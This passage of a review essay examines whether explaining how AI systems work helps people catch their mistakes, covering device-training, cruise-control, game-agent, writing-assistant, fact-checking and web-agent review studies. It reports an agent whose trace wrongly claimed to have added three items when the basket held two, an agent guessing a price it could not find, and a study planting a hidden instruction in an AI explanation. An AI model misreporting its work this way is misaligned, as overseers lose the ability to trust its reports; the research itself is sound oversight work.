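Even in diagnosis, people who had learned the model did not always do better. In one malfunction, the main accumulator's light was on but the phasers would not fire. The light showed that the accumulator was working, so the phaser bank had to be broken and trying the secondary accumulator was pointless. Most people in both groups tried it anyway. A week after training, two of the 18 people in the model group handled this fault correctly, compared with four of 19 in the rote group. The model group had passed a quiz on what the lights meant, but most did not work out that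 the phaser bank was broken. Sarter and Woods found the same kind of inert knowledge, which people have but fail to apply, in pilots.

The model group also more often made the mistake of declaring the device broken without pressing a firing button. Going by Kieras and Bovair's percentages, this happened about 49 times in the model group and 15 times in the rote group. These people had apparently wrongly inferred from the lights that the phasers could not fire. An incomplete understanding can make someone confident enough to skip the test that would have corrected them. In supervision, the equivalent mistake would be a false alarm.

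Staderman's doctoral thesis at Virginia Tech, *Communicating expertise in system operation and fault diagnosis to non-experts* (2003), reached a less favourable result with a version of the same device. Staderman put the panel on a computer screen and gave each of 50 students one of five displays. In each of 30 trials, the students had to find which of seven listed procedures worked. Those who saw only the panel did best, although Staderman had expected diagrams and arrows to help. They averaged 2.55 wrong tries and 25.6 seconds per trial, compared with 3.28 wrong tries and 34.2 seconds for those who saw the panel and the block diagram together.

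Staderman suggests that the second display cluttered the screen and that its layout did not match the panel's. Several students said they had never connected the display with the panel. Kieras and Bovair, by contrast, had taught the model explicitly and tested people on it before they started on the procedures. A diagram next to the controls is not a mental model, and someone who has to look back and forth between them may be worse off than someone who has only the controls.

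The task itself gave understanding little chance to show. One procedure was correct in 30% of trials, another in 20%, and each of the other five in 10%. A student who ignored the lights and tried all seven in order would have made an average of

(0.2 × 1) + 0.1 × (2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) = 2.2

wrong tries, fewer than any of the five groups. Staderman acknowledges that the task may have been too easy to reveal differences in understanding. The statistics are also weaker than they look, because the analysis treats the 250 trials in each group as independent when only ten people produced them. The thesis is a good reason to doubt that adding a diagram to a screen will help, but it says little about a model that people have actually learned.

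### Drivers who knew the limits of their cruise control

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set speed and slows it to maintain a distance from the car ahead. Its sensors can't handle every situation, so the driver sometimes has to take over. *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control* (Beggiato and Krems, 2013) reports a simulator study in which 51 drivers each read one of three descriptions of such a system. One description was correct, one left out the problems that would occur, and one added problems that never occurred. All the drivers then used the same system on the same 56-kilometre stretch of motorway three times in six weeks.

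Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, describes how the study measured attention. While driving, people worked continuously on a visual task unrelated to the road. A driver who expects trouble should look up and do less of the task, so drivers' rate of completing it showed what they were expecting. Those with the correct description of the system slowed down on the task when a situation arose that the system might not handle, while those with the idealised description did so only after they had met the problem once.

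Trust grew steadily among the correctly informed drivers, even though they encountered every problem the description had mentioned. Among drivers who had read the idealised description, trust fell from drive to drive and did not recover. Drivers who had read about imaginary problems began with less trust, but theirs grew too.

So a description can raise trust and still make people more alert at the right moments. This is better evidence about supervision than the phaser bank study, because the drivers had to decide when to pay attention. But they mainly learned a list of the system's limits, and the study cannot show whether explaining how the sensors work, without that list, would have had the same effect. It also measured how ready drivers were for a failure, not how often they caught one.

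The benefit was also fragile, because limitations that drivers had read about but never met tended to disappear from their mental models. By the second drive, they were paying less attention in the corresponding situations. Forgetting these limitations was harmless in the simulator, where they did not exist, but the same thing happened on real roads. For *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues had 15 people new to the system read the owner's manual and drive the same route ten times in two months. The drivers' learning, trust and acceptance levelled off after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours at the wheel. By the end, real limitations they had not encountered were fading from their mental models.

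Javaux's frequential simplification would predict this, since people easily forget a condition that never makes a difference. Such forgetting is a serious problem for teaching people about rare failures. A ticket buyer who reads on her first day that the agent keeps website defaults, and then makes 20 purchases where the defaults are right, may have forgotten the warning by the time a default is wrong. Beggiato's thesis recommends periodically reminding drivers of the system's limits.

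Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) studied how drivers respond when adaptive cruise control fails, in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*. They found that users' mental models of the system influenced their reaction to a failure, but their trust in it had no effect. This supports teaching users how a system works more directly than most of the evidence does, because it concerns a real response to a failure. But the researchers compared users of the system with non-users, so experience and other differences between drivers may explain part of the result. A cruise control failure also tends to be noticeable from the car's movement, while an AI agent's mistake in filling out a form gives no such cue.

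### Predicting a game-playing agent

Early researchers on AI systems inherited the idea that understanding a system helps its user, and their experiments mostly measured how well people could operate a system or predict its behavior. *Tell me more?* (Kulesza et al., 2012) found that people with better mental models of a music recommender were more successful at adjusting it. This finding concerns operation, and success was judged by the users' own satisfaction. The link could also run the other way, since people who adjust a system successfully have more chances to learn how it works.

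*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) tested how well people could predict an agent's actions. The agent had learned by trial and error to play a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies to destroy an opponent's. The researchers graphed which quantities in the game affect which others, with an action attached to each link. As the agent trained, their software estimated how strongly each action changed each quantity.

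The software could use this graph to answer questions such as "Why not build barracks?" It traced the chains of effects from the agent's action and from the alternative, then reported where they differed. In the researchers' example, the agent has one supply depot and would have chosen barracks if it had three. The user reads that the agent built a supply depot to have more of them, and eventually to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

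The 120 participants watched clips of the game and received either no explanation, a statement of which variables an action was likely to increase, or one of two causal explanations. They then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action, scoring two points for a correct answer and one for "I don't know".

| Explanation | Average score (of 16) |
|---|---|
| None | 8.53 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 |
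| Causal, detailed | 10.20 |
| Causal, abstract | 10.90 |

People given the abstract causal explanation did significantly better than those given no explanation or only the list of variables. The detailed version was not significantly different from any of the others, so the extra detail brought no visible benefit. The improvement from the abstract explanation was modest. People who had it got about 5.5 of the eight predictions right, compared with 4.2 for those with no explanation. These figures count only correct answers. The study's scoring also gave a point for each "I don't know", so someone who gave that answer every time would have scored 8.

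Madumal and colleagues expected that people who understood the agent better would also trust it more. But ratings of how confident people were in the agent, and of how predictable, reliable and safe it seemed, did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers suggest that people needed more time with the agent, or that it was not a trustworthy player. Average ratings were somewhat higher in the group given causal explanations, and with 30 people in each group, the study could have missed a small effect on trust. The result shows that people can get better at predicting an agent's actions without trusting it much more. The researchers did not test whether anyone became better at spotting the agent's bad moves.

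Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, point out that in a game where many units act at once, explanations that rely on links tied to single actions mostly show viewers what they can already see, such as that attacking units destroy the enemy's base. Their own graph connects strategic quantities, for example the numbers of barracks and long-range fighters. Eight experienced strategy-game players answered prediction questions with this graph and with a more conventional explanation, which rates how much each feature of the game contributed. They got eight out of eight right with the graph and four out of eight with the conventional explanation.

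Zhang and colleagues rightly call this evidence exploratory, since the study had only eight participants. The players also rated the graph's explanation of the agent highly for trust, but no comparison group rated an alternative. One player mistook a loop in the graph for a contradiction until the experimenter explained it, and a user at home would not have had that help.

Such a graph is also difficult to use for catching failures, because it summarises how the agent usually behaves and does not reproduce its internal reasoning. In a small version of the game, predictions from the graph matched 86% of the agent's actions. Even someone who had learned the graph perfectly would have no explanation for the other 14%, which could well include the agent's stranger mistakes.

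### An explanation that made people check less

A more recent experiment came closer to supervision, because half of the AI's advice was wrong. In *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams* (Narayanan and Feigh, 2025), 80 people were asked to place food and a generator on a map of a storm-struck city. One AI agent recommended where to put the food, and another recommended where to put the generator. Each agent also supplied a map that combined flooding with areas closed to traffic. For half of the participants, the two maps sometimes conflicted because one map was wrong. For the other half, the maps always matched, but both were wrong on six of the 12 tasks.

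Half of the people in each condition learned beforehand how the agents processed this information and how that affected the maps. Narayanan and Feigh expected this knowledge to help them judge the agents. When the maps matched, it did not affect the quality of their decisions. This is unsurprising, since the correct map was not available and knowledge of the agents could not replace it. When the maps conflicted, the people who had received no explanation made better decisions on average.

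The researchers attribute this to vigilance. People who did not know why the maps disagreed opened more of the information sources and took longer to decide. Those who knew the reason may have had what Narayanan and Feigh call an "illusion of understanding". But they improved significantly over the 12 tasks, by about one percentage point per task, while the other group's improvement of about 0.6 points per task was not significant. The researchers see this as a sign that the explanation helps later. It may, but the two rates are too close and too uncertain to show that one group learned faster.

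People who had received the explanation also agreed with the agents more often. To measure whether this reliance was appropriate, the researchers counted how often people accepted a correct suggestion or rejected a wrong one, and found no difference between the groups. They conclude that the explanation increased acceptance without causing overreliance.

That conclusion is doubtful when the agents are right only half of the time. Suppose, with invented figures, that people without the explanation accept 60% of correct suggestions and 30% of wrong ones. Their reliance is appropriate in 65% of cases. If the explanation leads them to accept 75% of correct suggestions, that total stays at 65% only if they also accept 45% of wrong ones. Their sensitivity, d′, remains about 0.8, so they tell good advice from bad no better than before. They have also become less willing to object, as their criterion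 for objecting, c, rises from −0.14 to 0.27. The real figures may differ, since a result of "no difference" doesn't rule out a small one, but a pure shift in criterion would produce this pattern of higher agreement and unchanged appropriateness.

With the explanation, people did work faster, and they reported less mental effort when the maps conflicted. That tradeoff may be worthwhile when speed matters more than the last few points of accuracy.

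### Why operating a system differs from catching its failures

Someone operating a device can usually tell whether it worked. The phasers fire or they don't, so a wrong idea about the selector soon leads to a failed attempt. Someone reviewing an agent's work may not get this feedback. The aquarium basket looks finished whether or not the tickets are at the resident price, so the buyer has to suspect a problem before her knowledge of the agent becomes useful.

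Being able to predict an agent helps a user catch only some of its failures. If an agent normally asks before paying and one day does not, a user with a good mental model will notice. But the same user would expect to see the residency box left empty, because the agent normally keeps the default. To recognise the empty box as a mistake, she also has to know about resident prices. Understanding the agent could even make the mistake harder to notice, much as knowing why two maps disagree can make the disagreement seem less worth investigating.

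Efficiency also has a different value for operators and overseers. Kieras and Bovair rightly counted skipping useless steps as a success, but for an overseer, some of the skipped steps may be checks that would have revealed a fault. People can therefore operate a system better but detect its faults less well, as did those who learned how the writing assistant worked.

The cruise-control results suggest that gains are most likely to carry over when the lesson includes the situations where the system needs help. Training on a system's error boundary extends this approach. If the lesson explains only the mechanism, the user still has to work out where the system will fail. Most people at the phaser panel did not work this out, even though the machine had only two accumulators and four lights and they had passed a quiz on it. A buyer who knows that the agent keeps website defaults still has to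 think of discounts, ticket types and optional insurance herself, so the lesson should probably mention them.

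## When explanations raise trust without improving error detection

The drivers who stayed alert had read about where their cruise control would fail. Most explanations of AI systems instead describe how the system works in general or why it gave a particular answer. People who receive such explanations often accept more of the system's work, but several experiments suggest that they don't get better at finding its mistakes.

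### The writing-assistant experiment

The closest test of this is an experiment by Rismani and colleagues with 48 people who used English daily but knew little about AI writing tools. Each had up to 20 minutes to write an application letter for a customer service job at an invented company. Whenever they pressed the Tab key, an AI assistant offered up to five ways to continue the text. The researchers had programmed it to put a spelling or grammar mistake in two of the five, picked at random.

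Beforehand, half of the participants (the use-only group) watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The mechanism group watched a nine-minute version that also explained that a language model writes a list of continuations based on the letter so far and any user instructions, and that the software filters the list before showing it. The mechanism group learned a good deal from this. For example, 79% of them knew about the filtering, compared with 21% of the use-only group.

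| | Use-only group | Mechanism group | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty suggestions accepted per 100 words | 0.6 | 1.1 | .015 |
| Faulty share of accepted suggestions | 14.6% | 22.6% | .084 |
| Agreement that the assistant was easy to use (1–5) | 3.88 | 4.38 | .022 |
| Agreement that its suggestions were error-free (1–5) | 1.71 | 2.13 | .072 |
| Researchers' rating of the letter's relevance (1–5) | 3.67 | 3.83 | .398 |

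Grammarly, a commercial grammar checker, also suggested more corrections per word for the mechanism group's letters. The difference was two-thirds of a standard deviation (d = 0.67), or roughly two extra corrections in a 300-word letter if the letters varied about equally in both groups. Both groups chose suggestions better than chance, since picking at random would have made 40% of the accepted ones faulty. The groups' letters did not differ significantly in relevance, flow or tone.

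### How much weight the result can bear

A pilot with eight people found the opposite. Faulty suggestions made up 11% of the suggestions accepted by people who had learned the mechanism, and 22% of those accepted by the others. The pilot is too small to outweigh the result from 48 people, but the reversal shows how unstable this measure is in small groups.

In the main study, the mechanism group also had fewer native English speakers (10 of 24) than the use-only group (16 of 24). Participants typed about 60% of each letter themselves, so some errors could have been their own. When the researchers adjusted for native language, neither measure of accepted faulty suggestions differed significantly between the groups (p = .073 and .132). They report no such adjustment for errors in the finished letters, so part of the difference in those errors may reflect who was in each group.

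The analysis of accepted suggestions was exploratory, and the researchers did not correct it for multiple comparisons. By a rough calculation from their averages, the mechanism group accepted only about 10% more suggestions per word. Most of the rise in accepted faulty suggestions per word therefore came from an increase in the share of accepted suggestions that were faulty, and that increase was not statistically significant by itself.

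The longer video could also have done harm by tiring people. One quiz question asked whether the assistant worked without AI. Everyone in the use-only group got it right, but a fifth of the mechanism group did not. Rismani and colleagues suspect that people misread the question, partly because they had just watched a longer video. If so, the same tiredness could have made them less careful with their letters.

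The lesson also could not have shown anyone which suggestions to distrust, because it covered how the language model, GPT-3.5, normally produces text, while the mistakes came from a separate step the researchers added for the experiment. The study therefore tests whether general knowledge of a system makes people more careful, but not whether knowing the cause of its errors would help.

Rismani and colleagues consider it plausible that the video made people trust the assistant too much, but they did not measure trust on a scale. The difference in ease of use did not meet the stricter threshold they set for testing five ratings at once (p < .01). On average, both groups disagreed that the suggestions were free of errors. In interviews, participants said they chose suggestions that sounded like them or fitted the sentence, so the mechanism group may have been concentrating on content. The experiment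 is a good reason to doubt that learning how a system works automatically improves supervision, but only weak evidence that such learning makes supervision worse.

### An explanation as a sign of competence

One proposed mechanism, which Rismani and colleagues suggest for their own result, is that people treat an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, regardless of the explanation's content. Viewers of their video also learned that the software filtered the suggestions, which may have given them a specific reason for confidence. They could easily have mistaken this for quality control, but the filter removed only duplicates and blocked content.

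The length of an explanation can have a similar effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers from language models with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The questions were multiple-choice or trivia, and the researchers expected most participants to know too little to judge the multiple-choice answers themselves. The models answered only 50% to 63% of the questions correctly, and people tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. The researchers then had the models write explanations of three lengths, with three degrees of expressed certainty. Longer explanations raised people's confidence in the answers even when the answers were no more accurate.

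Steyvers and colleagues also measured discrimination, which is how well people's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how confident they are overall. Discrimination is the counterpart of sensitivity. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, reports that longer explanations did not improve discrimination, but that it did improve when an explanation's opening words matched the model's internal confidence, with doubtful phrases introducing low-confidence answers. People evidently used the wording they were given, and benefited when it reflected the model's confidence. The models in this study are old, but people may well still assume that longer explanations are better.

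Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) measured trust as well as errors. They had 162 American adults check facts that an AI had extracted from three articles on protecting threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group could read the whole article, another saw three passages selected by a search method, and a third saw only an explanation written by a language model. The instructions described this explanation as a check by a different AI.

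People who saw the explanation rated their trust in the AI that had extracted the facts at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for those with the article and 4.3 for those with the passages. They accepted 86.5% of the facts, although only about 70% were right. The explanation seems to have raised their trust in the AI whose work they were checking, although they did not trust the explanation itself any more than the other groups trusted the article or the passages. As Irons and colleagues point out, accepting most of an AI's answers may also lead people to conclude that it is reliable.

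The researchers had prompted the model to justify every answer, right or wrong, so its explanations were hardly a neutral check, though they sometimes contradicted the answer anyway. The experiment is therefore a harsh test, but an agent's explanation of why it chose a particular ticket also justifies a choice it has already made.

People can become less likely to report errors without trusting the system more. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people an AI's verdict on a moral situation, with step-by-step reasoning that sometimes contained a planted error. Confident wording, such as "without doubt", lowered the odds of reporting an error by about 40% compared with neutral wording, but did not change how much people said they trusted the system.

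### The illusion of explanatory depth

People may also stop looking for errors because they overestimate how well they understand the system. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated this kind of overconfidence with everyday objects. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip or a can opener. For four items, they then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again.

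Rozenblit and Keil found that people rated their understanding lower after trying to explain something, and called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion was larger for causal mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Later studies found it in experts as well as novices.

A likely source of the illusion is that people confuse being able to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone connecting a phone to a wireless speaker who asks, "How does this work?" They want to know which buttons to press, not how radio waves work. Someone who has successfully sent an agent on 20 errands could similarly mistake a functional model of the agent for a structural one.

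An explanation might strengthen the illusion. According to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, learners seem particularly prone to overestimate their understanding when someone explains a topic to them, as in an online video. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one if they regard its source as an authority. Rismani's participants watched a video made by university researchers, so both conditions were present.

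The claim that this illusion leads people to miss errors is still mostly an inference. Rozenblit and Keil measured the overconfidence that people already had, and their participants ended the session less confident in their understanding than they began. Rismani and colleagues tested what people knew about the assistant but did not ask how well they thought they understood it. A direct test would have some people write down how an assistant works before using it, and check whether they caught more errors than people who had only watched the video.

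The closest evidence from AI use is about how people judge their own work. Koch describes a study by Fernandes and colleagues in which 246 people solved logic problems like those in law school admissions tests. Access to a language model raised scores by about three points, but participants overestimated their scores by about four points. People who overestimate their results by that much have little reason to recheck them, although these participants were solving problems, not supervising an agent.

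### Reasoning that takes the place of checking

A plausible explanation of an answer can make checking it seem unnecessary. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 non-experts to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims, including one that a windmill never generates as much energy as it takes to build. For each claim, participants saw the verdict and how certain the AI was, and could click to open two source documents. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others an explanation of the AI's uncertainty. The researchers recorded which documents people opened, so they could observe whether participants checked the evidence.

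Among people who saw no explanation, 83% opened both documents for every claim, compared with 57% of those who saw an explanation of the verdict and 55% of those who saw an explanation of the uncertainty. People followed wrong advice 36% of the time without an explanation, 39% with an explanation of the verdict and 32% with an explanation of the uncertainty, but these differences were not significant. The explanations replaced some checking, but nearly everyone still opened some of the evidence, which was apparently enough to keep them from following wrong advice more often.

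People may not check the explanation either. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), participants predicted from a table of data whether a student would drop out of university, then saw an AI's prediction and could change their answer. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong option, and 87% of the people shown it did not follow it. Some may have read the instruction and ignored it because it made no sense. But participants spent only about half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed, and it agreed with everyone who was shown the instruction. An agent's error can escape notice for the same reason, as it did with the aquarium basket.

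Reading every step is also hard work. Users interviewed for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found AI reasoning too long, repetitive and poorly organised. They had trouble following it when the model corrected itself or jumped between points, and several checked it with a web search or their own knowledge.

Even careful readers can miss an omitted step. Park and colleagues planted three kinds of error in chains of reasoning and asked participants directly whether each chain contained an error. Participants reported one in 69% of self-contradictory chains and 66% of those with invented details, but in only 39% of those that skipped an essential step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the clean chains. To notice a missing step, a reader has to know what should have been there. Park and colleagues found that such omissions were also the most common error in the ordinary reasoning of six models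 that work with images and text.

Every participant saw some reasoning, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have found more errors without it. The direct question probably also made participants more critical than they would be in ordinary use.

### Worse at seeing errors, or slower to object?

Separating sensitivity (d′) from the response criterion (c) requires data on how people treated both faulty and sound work. Rismani's experiment cannot separate them cleanly, because writers chose among five suggestions, and leaving one out did not mean they objected to it. The estimates below are based on percentages published by Irons and colleagues, Warren and colleagues, and Spillner and colleagues, whose experiments provide both kinds of data.

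| Task and condition | Objected when the AI was wrong | Objected when the AI was right | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted facts, full article | 74% | 9% | 1.97 | 0.35 |
| Extracted facts, selected passages | 81% | 16% | 1.87 | 0.07 |
| Extracted facts, AI explanation | 41% | 2% | 1.83 | 1.15 |
| Fact-checking, no explanation | 64% | 27% | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| Fact-checking, verdict explained | 61% | 24% | 0.98 | 0.22 |
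| Fact-checking, uncertainty explained | 68% | 29% | 1.03 | 0.05 |
| Student outcomes, text explanation, no AI experience | 27% | 23% | 0.11 | 0.68 |
| Student outcomes, text explanation, AI experience | 63% | 49% | 0.36 | −0.15 |

Participants objected by rejecting the fact in the first task, choosing to do more research in the second, and keeping their own answer instead of the AI's in the third. The values of c are therefore comparable only within a task.

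In the task with extracted facts, the explanation barely changed how well people told right facts from wrong ones, but it made them much less likely to reject a fact. Out of 100 facts, 30 of them wrong, people with the explanation would accept about 18 wrong ones and reject one right one, while people with the full article would accept eight wrong ones and reject six right ones. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly (81% with the explanation and 86% with the full article).

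These estimates are rough because they rest on group averages, and because when people reject only 2% of sound work, an error of one percentage point in that rate noticeably changes d′. The explanation also sometimes said that the fact was wrong. This would have revealed some errors to people, and could hide a loss in their own ability to find them.

In the fact-checking experiment, where people could open the evidence with one click, the explanations made little difference to either measure. The contrast with Irons's result suggests that explanations do more harm when they replace the evidence than when they accompany it. But the two experiments differed in many other ways, so this needs a direct test.

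For student outcomes, 73% of people without experience of AI gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one after seeing a text explanation, and 77% gave up a wrong answer for the AI's correct one. They followed the AI almost regardless of whether it was right. People with experience gave up a correct answer only 37% of the time, but they also accepted the AI's correction only 51% of the time. Experience seems to have made people more sceptical but only slightly more discerning. With bar charts instead of text, experienced people changed their minds slightly more often when the AI was wrong (59%) than when it was right (53%).

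Participants reported their own experience, and the experienced ones may have differed from the rest in other ways too. Spillner and colleagues also describe the split between right and wrong advice without statistically testing the differences between these groups. The result is still a warning for anyone designing explanations for non-expert overseers, who are most likely to resemble the inexperienced group. Across all participants, final decisions took four times as long with text explanations as with no explanation, so the inexperienced group did not skip the text.

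A similar estimate from Park's percentages gives a d′ of about 1.5 for contradictions, 1.4 for invented details and 0.7 for missing steps. Explanations can also make an overseer stricter. Chen and colleagues found that more detailed accounts made some language models reject more correct work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which studies people reviewing AI-assisted writing, also scores missed errors and needless objections separately.

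*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) has the most informative design. It compares six ways of presenting an AI's reasoning. Participants see both error-free and faulty reasoning, and can answer that there is no error. If they think there is one, they must identify the step where it occurs, which distinguishes finding the error from guessing that one exists.

### When explanations reduce overreliance

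Some explanations help because they make an answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people rely on the AI too much when checking its answer takes more effort than it seems to be worth. They tested this with mazes, in which an AI predicted the correct exit. Solving a large maze takes effort, but if the explanation shows the route, a person only has to follow it and see whether it runs into a wall. Explanations that made checking easier in this way also reduced overreliance.

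A good explanation of this kind makes its errors as easy to see as its successes. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes a quiz question that asked which element lies midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI answered carbon, with 93% confidence. Its method was right but its arithmetic was wrong, and anyone who knows that boron is number 5 and fluorine is number 9 can see within seconds that the answer is number 7, nitrogen. The quiz team had already guessed nitrogen and kept that answer.

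Gor and colleagues recorded 24 such quiz matches, in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI systems. Teams first agreed on an answer, then saw two AI answers with explanations and could change their own. When an explanation cited specific clues from the question, teams abandoned a wrong answer 12% more often. This shows that they accepted good advice more often, not that they caught more of the AI's errors. The players were experts, and the explanations were not randomly assigned, so systems that cited clues may have been better in other ways.

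The best signs that an AI's answer was correct were an understanding of the question and coherent reasoning in its explanation, but the players' choices depended more on whether the explanation contained quotations and resembled the question's wording. Citing evidence was the only feature among the six best predictors of both correctness and the players' choices. Explanations should therefore cite evidence, but misleading explanations can contain quotations too, so people still have to read what is quoted.

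Evidence can save time even without an accompanying argument. People who saw Irons's selected passages took 33 seconds per fact, compared with 46 for those who had the whole article, and they caught at least as many errors. The passages may work less well for answers that draw on an entire document, such as a summary of a study's recommendations. People with the full article were more accurate on these answers, but the difference was not statistically significant.

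Explanations can also help people notice where their own reasoning differs from the AI's. Koch cites research by von Zahn and colleagues in which explanations that made this difference clear improved people's judgement of when to delegate a decision. If the ticket agent said, "I chose standard admission because it suits most visitors," it would be defending the purchase. If it instead said, "I left the Washington resident box empty because you didn't say where you live," the buyer could compare that with what she knows and correct it without learning anything about language models.

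## How well people find errors when they review an agent's work

Most of those experiments asked people to judge one answer at a time. An agent's run can include dozens of pages, clicks and small decisions, and the user often returns only after it ends. The result can look complete even if the agent made a mistake along the way.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues examined how people review an agent's runs in three studies with twelve participants each. They used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system in which an agent works in a web browser. Users can edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and approve important actions.

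### Reviewing the full trace

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, as people might when an agent is slow and they are busy. They asked the agent to add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant's online basket, to list every tuna appetiser on a recipe website, and to work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they visited four times a year. They could follow each run through its full trace.

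Of the attempts that finished, one of nine went wrong on the pizza task, five of ten on the recipe task and ten of twelve on the aquarium task. The most common problem on the aquarium task was that the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it, which happened in six attempts. Participants noticed the estimate in three of them, but none of those three reached the correct answer. The researchers did not count the empty residency box as a mistake, because they accepted the agent's default choices unless a participant had asked for something different.

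These results measure how well the person and the agent did together, so they don't show how many errors people overlooked. Someone can see a mistake and fail to get it fixed, or decide it doesn't matter. One participant saw that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and thought that was "probably good enough". Another noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, but said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

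In one case, the trace itself was wrong. A participant who wanted garlic puffs and fries with the pizza read in the trace that the agent had added three items and believed it, but the basket contained only two. The text of a trace is the agent's own account of its work, so a user has to check it against the screenshots or the website.

Many participants looked first at the final result and opened the trace only if something seemed odd. This is understandable, since they found the trace long and repetitive, but reviewers who work this way can miss a wrong total that looks plausible.

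### Three ways to summarise a run

For the second study, the researchers added three kinds of summary to the trace. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A cited summary briefly explained the answer, with phrases linked to the relevant screenshots. A specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, followed by the assumptions the agent had made.

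Participants judged three finished runs for each kind of summary, two wrong and one right. They could call each output correct or incorrect, or say they had too little information to tell.

| Summary | Wrong outputs judged correctly | Right outputs judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Cited summary | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

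People did best with the list of requirements and assumptions, but they also took about a third longer with it. The ranking is uncertain because each summary design was tested on different tasks, and some errors may have been easier to see. The scoring also differed between designs. The researchers accepted "too little information" as a correct judgement for both wrong outputs with the cited summary, but for only one of the two with each of the other designs.

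### How a reasonable process hides an error

When participants accepted a wrong output, they often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. "The steps it followed from the plan seem logical," one wrote. Sensible steps are good evidence that the agent understood the task, but they give little indication of whether it carried out each step correctly. A flowchart of the aquarium errand might include a box labelled "find ticket prices", which would look the same whether the agent had found the child's price or guessed it. The guess is more likely to appear in a list of assumptions.

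People can see from a flowchart that an agent skipped a step. In one task, the agent had to find highly rated hikes in Yellowstone that at least three people with children had recommended. One participant saw from the flowchart that the agent had never read the individual reviews to check whether the reviewers had children. But another participant thought the flowchart was little use for finding errors unless one of the steps was based on a wrong assumption.

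Some participants judged the agent's process by asking whether they would have done the same. This is a sensible use of a mental model, and it can catch an agent that uses a strange method. It does not catch an agent that makes a slip while using an ordinary method, and it can also fail when the person and the agent overlook the same thing.

Hiding the process also causes problems. When participants used the list of requirements, they had trouble seeing how the agent had reached its answer. They went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the cited summary.

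### A faster review that caught no more errors

The third study tested an interface that combined the best features of the earlier ones. It marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked each item to the relevant screenshot and part of the trace. Twelve new participants judged four outputs with this interface and four with the original layout. Half of the outputs were wrong.

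Overall accuracy was 73% with the original layout and 77% with the combined interface. The estimated effect was small (Hedges' g = 0.18, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to 0.94), and the true effect could be anything from a moderate loss to a large gain. The counts in this table follow from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report, but are not in the published results.

| | Original layout | Combined interface |
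|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right outputs accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong output | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right output (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong output (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People caught the same number of errors with either interface. The whole gain in accuracy came from two fewer wrongful rejections. Those two answers would raise d′ from about 1.4 to 2.2, so a difference in d′ means little in a study of this size. Participants found errors faster with the combined interface, but the confidence interval for that effect also includes zero.

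The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original layout, people were less confident when they accepted a wrong output than when they accepted a right one, so their doubts could have prompted them to check again. With the combined interface, they were about equally confident in both cases. This result needs repeating, because there were only 11 missed errors with each interface and the confidence interval barely excludes zero.

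The researchers suspect that the green ticks contributed. They added the ticks by hand but based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met also got a tick. Users could easily mistake the ticks for an independent check. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere.

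In daily life, people might catch fewer than 13 of 24 errors. Participants in this study knew their job was to judge the output, and many redid the task themselves in the browser. Several said they would not take that much trouble over an everyday errand.

The participants in all three studies were technology-company employees who had used agents before, so the results do not directly measure how well non-experts find errors. In other studies, the participants were more like ordinary users, but each study has only some of the features of supervising an agent.

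### Business users with a warning and a bonus

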